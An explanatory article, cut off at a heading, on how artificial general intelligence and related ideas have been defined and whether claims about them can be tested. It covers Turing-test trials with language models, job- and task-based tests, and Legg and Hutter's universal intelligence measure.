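# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, whole brain emulation and "brain in a box", and whether they can be tested

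## What makes a claim about future machine minds testable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability. Whole brain emulation (WBE) means software, built from a scan of a particular brain, that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A "brain in a box in a basement", or "brain in a box", is a scenario in which a small team with modest computing power builds an AI that quickly outgrows the rest of the world. People who forecast the arrival of human-level machines use all three terms, often in the same argument.

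The terms name different kinds of thing. AGI is an ability, regardless of how a machine acquires it. WBE is a method whose result must also resemble the original brain, so an emulation that did brilliant work but behaved nothing like that brain would have failed as an emulation. Brain in a box is a scenario, defined partly by who builds the machine, how much hardware they use, and how fast it pulls ahead. If a large company built an undoubted AGI over ten years in a row of data centres, that would settle the argument about AGI and count against the brain in a box, but leave WBE untested.

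Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. Following Karl Popper, they count a statement as falsifiable if someone who believes it should expect to see different things from someone who does not. They sort predictions into dated forecasts, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (anyone who does this will succeed) and general statements about the field, including claims that AI is impossible. "AGI by 2030" is a dated forecast. They give scanning a brain and simulating the scan as an example of a plan, and the brain in a box fits their scenario category.

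### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it, Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance between states. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote this definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, but omit the words "industrial or military",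 which makes it look more like a modern definition than it was.

The term spread from a later coinage. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the provisional title "Real AI". They thought that too controversial and asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked it because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether programs have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of "artificial general intelligence" only some years later.

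The book's description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues also quote, required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were new to the system. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it doesn't compare the system with humans. The two founding definitions therefore differed on whether AGI has to equal people.

Later users changed the meaning of AGI further. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees the term as a reaction to projects like the chess machine Deep Blue, meant to return the field to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone doing narrower work. Definitions also dropped physical skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky had expected a machine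 that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, but robots continued to struggle with doorknobs, and AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

In September 2026, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. By then, the term had been defined in so many ways that there was good precedent for both agreeing and disagreeing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, judges that machines met some of the older definitions years ago and still fall short of others. Part of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

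### Concepts, procedures and rules for settling

Most people have a concept of a good driver and would agree on the clear cases. A driving test is an operational definition, a stated procedure that decides who counts as one. An examiner watches the candidate drive on public roads for a set time and fails anyone who exceeds a maximum number of faults. If two parents bet on whether their daughter will be a good driver by her nineteenth birthday, they also need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecast or bet. These rules should cover whether a licence for automatic cars counts, and what happens if the test centre cancels her appointment and her birthday passes before she can take the test.

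Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on road signs has little construct validity as a test of driving, since a candidate can get full marks without ever having touched a steering wheel. The exam may still appear valid among ordinary learners, because those who study the signs probably also practise on the road, so high marks and good driving go together. That link disappears for candidates who have only memorised the answers.

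Mitchell argues in Scientific American that school and bar exams cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a machine with a human's score may lack the other abilities that a human with that score has. Burnell and colleagues give an example from their own framework. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures its ability to search instead.

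A bet with unambiguous rules can therefore still be about the wrong thing. Writing on AGI has the opposite fault at least as often, that of describing a rich concept without giving a procedure to test for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

### Five things to fix

Whoever wants to make a testable claim about a future machine has to fix:

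1. what counts as the system;
2. which tasks or properties it must show;
3. compared with whom, and at what level;
4. under what conditions (tools, time, cost, human help);
5. who judges, and by when.

A testable claim has to specify which system it is about. A modern AI product is a model plus a harness, the software that controls what the model can remember, see and do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer on being given a calculator. The effect can be large. According to the AGI Society's report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the organisers' standard harness, and 99.9% with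 one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. One system can also get credit for another's work. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only formalised and verified it.

"General" cannot mean able to do every possible task. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) discusses an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence does better than average in every possible circumstance. This argument does not rule out AGI, and it hardly constrains the future, because it is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation that any human will ever meet. A testable claim needs a list of tasks, or a rule for choosing them, and must specify whether physical work is included.

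"Human-level" is also vague, because the human might be the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting where it falls in that distribution. A machine that beats half of the sample and one that beats 99% of it could both be called human-level, though years of progress might separate them.

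A testable claim also specifies the conditions of the test. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and tools. They point out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more valuable than one that takes six hours. The claim should also state the cost and any human help, such as an engineer restarting the machine whenever it gets stuck.

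The choice of judge can affect how accurate a forecast appears as much as actual events do. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of forecasts for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers make 531 assessments, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify 11%. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned rated 102 of 108 forecasts (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%) as right. The reviews divided the book into forecasts differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but differences in counting alone cannot explain the gap between 42% and 94%.

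Take the claim "AGI is feasible by 2030". As it stands its author can hardly lose. If no such machine appears, it was feasible and nobody paid for it; if some impressive product appears, that was AGI. Here is one way to fill in the five parts, with invented numbers:

> By 31 December 2030, at least one AI system on public sale will complete at least 90 of 100 unpublished office tasks as well as or better than the median of ten professionals in the relevant occupation. The tasks include five from each of twenty occupations. The system must be a single fixed version and use only the tools its developer supplies. The professionals and the system get the same instructions, the same web access and eight hours per task. Running the system may not cost more than the professional's fee, and nobody may help it once it has started. An independent institute sets the tasks, hires graders who do not know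 whose work they are reading, and publishes the scores by 31 March 2031.

If the best system scores 89, the claim is false. The institute may never run the test, so the parties should agree beforehand that the claim is void in that case. The claim also replaces "feasible" with "will complete", which a grader can check.

None of this makes it the right test of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must handle month-long projects, or change a tyre, can accept the result and still deny that AGI exists. That disagreement is about construct validity, and it is much narrower than the original one. Whoever coined the original slogan may also disown the rewritten version. Armstrong and Sotala do not consider this fatal when they extract predictions from other people's work, but they warn against the debating trick of broadening an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own.

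### "Possible in principle" and "by a given date"

One of the founding documents of AI research contains both kinds of claim. In their 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also predicted that ten men working through the summer of 1956 would make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

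The Dartmouth conjecture is that at least one possible machine could simulate intelligence. A single success would prove it, but each failure rules out only one of endlessly many designs. Refuting it would take a general law, such as the conservation of energy, which rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those nobody has thought of. Some philosophers have proposed such laws for AI. In 1961, John Lucas argued that a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, which Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, whereas a human could. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this argument tacitly assumes a real program on a real computer is more like an all-knowing formal system than like a person. A single success would refute Lucas's claim, but no number of failures could prove it.

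The date sets a point at which the prediction can be checked. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged the Dartmouth predictions very wrong, since the tasks proved far harder than the organisers expected. The wording still leaves some room for dispute, because "a significant advance" has no threshold and the workshop did start research in many of the field's branches. Machines now use language fluently, which is strong evidence for the conjecture but doesn't support the schedule.

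A claim that something is "feasible by 2030" has a date, but it is hard to test because it is about what someone could do, and the date can pass without anyone having tried. Plans have the same weakness. The plan to produce a mind by scanning a brain at a specified level of detail and simulating it cannot fail until somebody tries it. However, Armstrong and colleagues credit the whole brain emulation plan with testable predictions for the near and medium term, so observers can learn something before an emulation is finished.

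### What past predictions looked like

Armstrong and Sotala tried to reduce published predictions to statements that an observation could contradict. Some already were, such as Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart, but even this forecast doesn't specify who the judges are or how long they talk. Other predictions needed interpretation, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" for 2040. A reader had to search the paper for what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not.

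Some arguments seem to predict nothing. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that running a program does not amount to understanding, but granted that a program might behave exactly like a person, so no behaviour could count against his conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala extract a prediction from the intuition behind it. If only brains understand, and if being conscious makes it easier to seem conscious, then a project that works with modified human brains should produce a conscious-seeming machine more readily than one that works with algorithms. The 2014 paper widens this to "brain-like" components and calls it too early to judge. But it is unclear whether an artificial neural network on ordinary chips is "brain-like", and how today's chatbots bear on the prediction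 depends on whether it is.

The dated forecasts had a different problem, because the predictors did not all mean the same machine. The 2012 study used a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Some of these dates were for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at essentially all intellectual work, and others were for something a little below human level. Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year by hand. He took the midpoint of any range, and he left the dates for weaker or stronger machines unadjusted because he judged them few and roughly balanced. The resulting years varied widely. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues left out every date beyond 2100, and the standard deviation was still 26 years.

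Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were written, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. One common explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove the predictor wrong within a career. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

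The study's best-known result was that experts and non-experts predict alike, and it is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked as resting on "expert authority", which describes how someone argued and not who they were. Five people, Kurzweil among them, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which also undercuts the 2014 paper, where the same comparison appears. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

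| Who predicted | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but people who explicitly work on AGI do seem to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses an edited version of the same collection, shows the same pattern. In its comparison with surveys, people who volunteer a date in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer a questionnaire, so a database of public statements is probably biased toward early dates.

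## Early tests: conversation, coffee-making and paid work

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean running an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. Within a paragraph, he replaced the question with one about a parlour game, which he could express in "relatively unambiguous words".

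### The imitation game

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the game. The interrogator sits in another room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, but the man can make the same claims she does. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The test therefore compares two error rates and has no fixed pass mark. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In most versions since then, a machine and a person have each tried to seem human.

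The players type their answers, which hides their bodies and voices, and the questioner can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The player takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away. Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He replied that nobody need worry about this if some machine does play well. On this view, a pass counts in a machine's favour even though a failure proves little.

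Turing's question was about what "imaginable" computers could do in principle, not what the computers of 1950 could do. He also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the five minutes and the 70% belong to this forecast and not to the test itself. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, a prediction that an opinion poll could settle.

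### Later rules for passing

Organisers who wanted to run the game had to supply the rules Turing had left out, and their rules differed. From 1990 Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that passed at his annual competition. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the winner would have to fool half the judges during thirty minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and pictures, though the organisers had not yet fixed the exact terms. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng recalls that programs needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence.

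In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of its judges that it was human, according to Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*. That means at most 67% identified it correctly. Turing had forecast that the figure would be no higher than 70% by 2000, so Goostman met his threshold fourteen years late. Posing as a child also made its ignorance easier to excuse. Ray Kurzweil had bet money that a machine would pass the test, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

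The money was in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, made in 2002, which supplies the details missing from Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they agree on, or their stand-ins, form a committee. It picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

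1. At least two of the three judges call it human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer does this before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Each session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. They also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally, so judges who qualify may be hard to find in 2029 if the definition is read strictly.

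The bet is still open. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have answered a question about it, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and they give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### Trials with language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each interrogator held two text chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak program.

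All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and facts about the study. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and does not know much about the world. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

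| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if the rate at which interrogators judge it to be the human is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With the persona, both models passed in both groups, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Without it, both models failed among the students. Turing's 1950 forecast used a much lower threshold of 30%, which both models exceeded on the combined figures even without the persona. ELIZA came within three percentage points of that threshold among the Prolific participants, which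 suggests that the threshold was never demanding.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's share, which raises the question of whether the model passed or the people who wrote the prompt did. Jones and Bergen call this a distinction without a difference, since people programmed ELIZA too, and a developer could train a model to behave this way without any prompt. The difference still matters for a testable claim, because "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" is true with the persona and doubtful without it. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

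A journal version of the study appeared in 2026, and other researchers have since tried the game elsewhere. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran it in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They had the model write its own persona and told it to match the length of the human's answers. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed under the rule they had registered beforehand. With so few verdicts, judges would have had to be right about two times in three for the result to differ significantly from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

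Machines have done worse when people can hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a trial with spoken dialogue, people correctly judged 84% of the conversations between a human and a machine. Asking the machine to imitate a particular person also makes the game harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages, and the researcher's friends and colleagues tried to tell the two apart. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish that result from guessing.

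### What a pass shows

A pass shows that a particular group of interrogators, under particular conditions, could not reliably identify the machine. Jones and Bergen describe this as a measure of substitutability, meaning that the machine can stand in for a person in a short chat without the other party noticing. The result is useful to anyone worried about fraud or about jobs that consist of short chats, but they don't regard it as a direct test of intelligence.

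Critics have long objected that the game measures imitation and the judge's credulity. ELIZA's 23% partly supports them, although some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude and they did not expect an AI to be, which is hard to call gullible. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a human, so a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain a pass, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair point, but the persona's very short answers gave interrogators little evidence, and the median game lasted only eight messages.

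A judge can fail to identify a machine because its text contains no clues or because the judge misses them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these possibilities by collecting answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories, then showing judges one answer of each kind. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy, so the text did contain clues. On a scale where 0 means guessing, human judges scored 0.27 when asked to pick the human answer and 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored about 2 on both tasks.

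These were single answers, not conversations, but much the same seems to hold for Jones and Bergen's games. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of transcripts from those games, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked the human in 78% of pairs, whereas the original interrogators had been right in 53% of their games. Passing the test in 2025 therefore depended a lot on judges missing clues in the conversations.

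Longer conversations may make the Turing test harder to pass. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), language models judged one another. When Google's Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected the imitation 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. If human judges improve similarly with longer conversations, the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet are a much harder test than five minutes of chat.

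Segersven and Henttonen think the word "mimicry" understates what passing requires, because fluent talk in a community normally takes knowledge people pick up by living in it. In an earlier trial among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Colloquial Finnish misled Finnish judges, who took it as the mark of a human in 23 exchanges and were right twice and wrong 15 times.

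John Searle's objection would apply even to a perfect test with perfect judges. The man in his Chinese Room would pass a Turing test in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word, so in Searle's view no behaviour can establish understanding. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, questions the contrast between simulating something and doing it. A computer with a program for composing in the style of Bach really writes music, good or bad. Searle would deny that the same is true of understanding.

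Most forecasts don't depend on this argument, because they are only about what a machine will do. If someone predicts that a machine will do a paralegal's work by 2030, a law firm can check the work without knowing whether the machine understands any law. But Searle's objection counts against anyone who predicts that a machine will have a mind and offers a conversation as proof.

### Tests of action

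At a workshop in Tennessee in 2009, AGI researchers looked for tasks that only a general intelligence could do. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, one complaint about the Turing test was that a machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent. Researchers around this time proposed tests of useful work as alternatives.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, proposed an employment test in 2005. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he wrote that programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and that the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably would measure progress. His reply to colleagues who would call this far too difficult was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He took his examples from a public list of job classifications, and they included receptionist, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage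 and family counsellor.

The employment test takes its tasks from outside AI research and gives a score rather than a pass or fail. It doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, what the machine may cost, or what fraction of jobs is enough. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, but counting automated jobs doesn't distinguish one such system from a thousand specialised ones. MIRI notes that later in the paper he weakened the condition from doing the jobs to being able to automate them, because many of today's jobs will disappear. This raises the same problem as "feasible", since people might never try to automate the jobs. MIRI suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, but admitted that probably no single human could pass them all.

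No system had met Nilsson's test by late 2026. His list of jobs includes a lot of manual work, and results are mixed even on computer tasks. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which the AGI Society collected in September 2026, include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither figure measures the share of jobs the model can do. The Wikipedia article describes the employment test as doing one economically important job at least as well as the people who hold it. That version is far easier than Nilsson's, and machines can plausibly pass it. OpenAI's definition of AGI also refers to economically valuable work.

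Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", proposed in January 2026, keeps the paid work but not the manual tasks. A judge designs several days of work for a remote worker with a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. The judge reveals nothing in advance, so developers cannot tune a model to the tasks. Ng considers such tuning a weakness of fixed benchmarks. However, the result depends heavily on which job the judge chooses, and Ng does not say how many jobs a machine would have to do.

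The coffee test grew out of a 2007 prediction by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a stranger's home. J. Storrs Hall turned this into a test at the Tennessee workshop, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. The robot starts at the front door, knocks, and explains itself to a householder who has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

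This test specifies the task and conditions more precisely than most definitions of AGI do, but it leaves out the number of houses, the required success rate, the time limit and how much breakage is allowed. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old with a week's practice could do the task in the vast majority of homes. That suggests a possible pass mark, though they did not set one.

They also argued that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because programming a robot for every kitchen would cost more than giving it a general ability to learn. Past examples make this argument hard to rely on. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, and that Google's early driverless cars relied on detailed, pre-made maps. A robot might likewise become good at kitchens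 and little else. No robot appears to have passed the test. Ceolin's *The Wozniak Coffee Test* describes the task as still beyond AI, but the article is undated and robots are improving.

In 2012 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes "in the same way as humans" and gets its degree. The university judges the robot by its existing standards, which were not written with machines in mind, and the work lasts for years and covers many kinds of task. It is hard to decide what counts as "the same way". A robot that has to find the lecture hall and handle laboratory glassware faces a different test from a program that receives the textbook as a file. For a related test in a high school, Adams and colleagues allowed hidden staff to do the machine's seeing and hearing. The choice of degree also matters, and a university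 could prevent a pass by refusing to admit the robot.

No machine appears to have earned a degree this way, although the Wikipedia article notes that language models pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. Exams alone are weaker evidence for a machine than for a student, for the reason Melanie Mitchell gave about bar exams. In 2013 MIRI ranked the student test as probably harder than making coffee, but the written part of a degree turned out to be the easier of the two for machines.

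## Intelligence as success in unfamiliar environments: Legg and Hutter's measure and ARC-AGI

Making coffee and earning a degree are tasks chosen in advance, so a developer can build a machine that does them and little else. Some researchers have instead defined intelligence as success in situations for which nobody has prepared the system. The best-known definition of this kind is Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula. Another, from 2019, led to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests whose results figured in the AGI claims of September 2026.

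### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, wrote *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with Marcus Hutter. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

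To make this mathematical, they treat every problem as an exchange of signals between an agent and its environment. The agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange repeats. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are board positions, and the reward comes with a win. Nobody explains the goal to the agent, so it has to work out the goal from the rewards, as a rat does when an experimenter feeds it for pressing the right lever.

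The formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history of actions, observations and rewards so far into a next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that turns the same history into the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
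- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are needed because E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 as wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports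 judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

A toy version has three environments, two agents and invented numbers. In the first environment, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons. The third is chess. Real environments would need much longer programs.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of a chess program | Reward of a simple learner |
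|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.038** | **0.288** |

The simple learner scores more than seven times as much as the chess program, although it cannot play chess. Becoming a perfect chess player would raise its score by less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise reason that theSChess computer Deep Blue would rank below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

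AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. It is unclear where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human eyes and ears. The formula therefore ranks agents without identifying a human-level score, which a forecast of AGI needs.

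### Why nobody can calculate the score

The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the agent's endless interaction with each of them. A finite sample could approximate those sums. K is a deeper obstacle, because being certain that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never finish running, and no general method can identify which ones.

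Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and defended their definition by comparing it to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and then keep improving the tests. That is reasonable for a theorist, but forecasters have to use one of the imperfect tests.

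The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a universal computer called the reference machine, and they leave the choice of machine open. Switching machines changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. They expected the effect to be minor for simple machines and highly intelligent agents.

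The fixed number can be large, though, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Suppose that in the toy example the reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, while the two button games take 5 and 6 bits. The chess program now scores 0.505 and the simple learner 0.036, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment, in which an agent that ever departs from that behaviour receives no further reward. By a similar construction, an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that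 Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter himself had proposed with Legg, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, so it is hard to defend the measure by calling such machines contrived. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, but found that the calculation has no solution.

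Even with a sensible reference machine, a few trivial environments dominate the score. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight, so an agent that did badly in them would score poorly even if it excelled in complex ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity below 100 bits determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

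### Two usable versions

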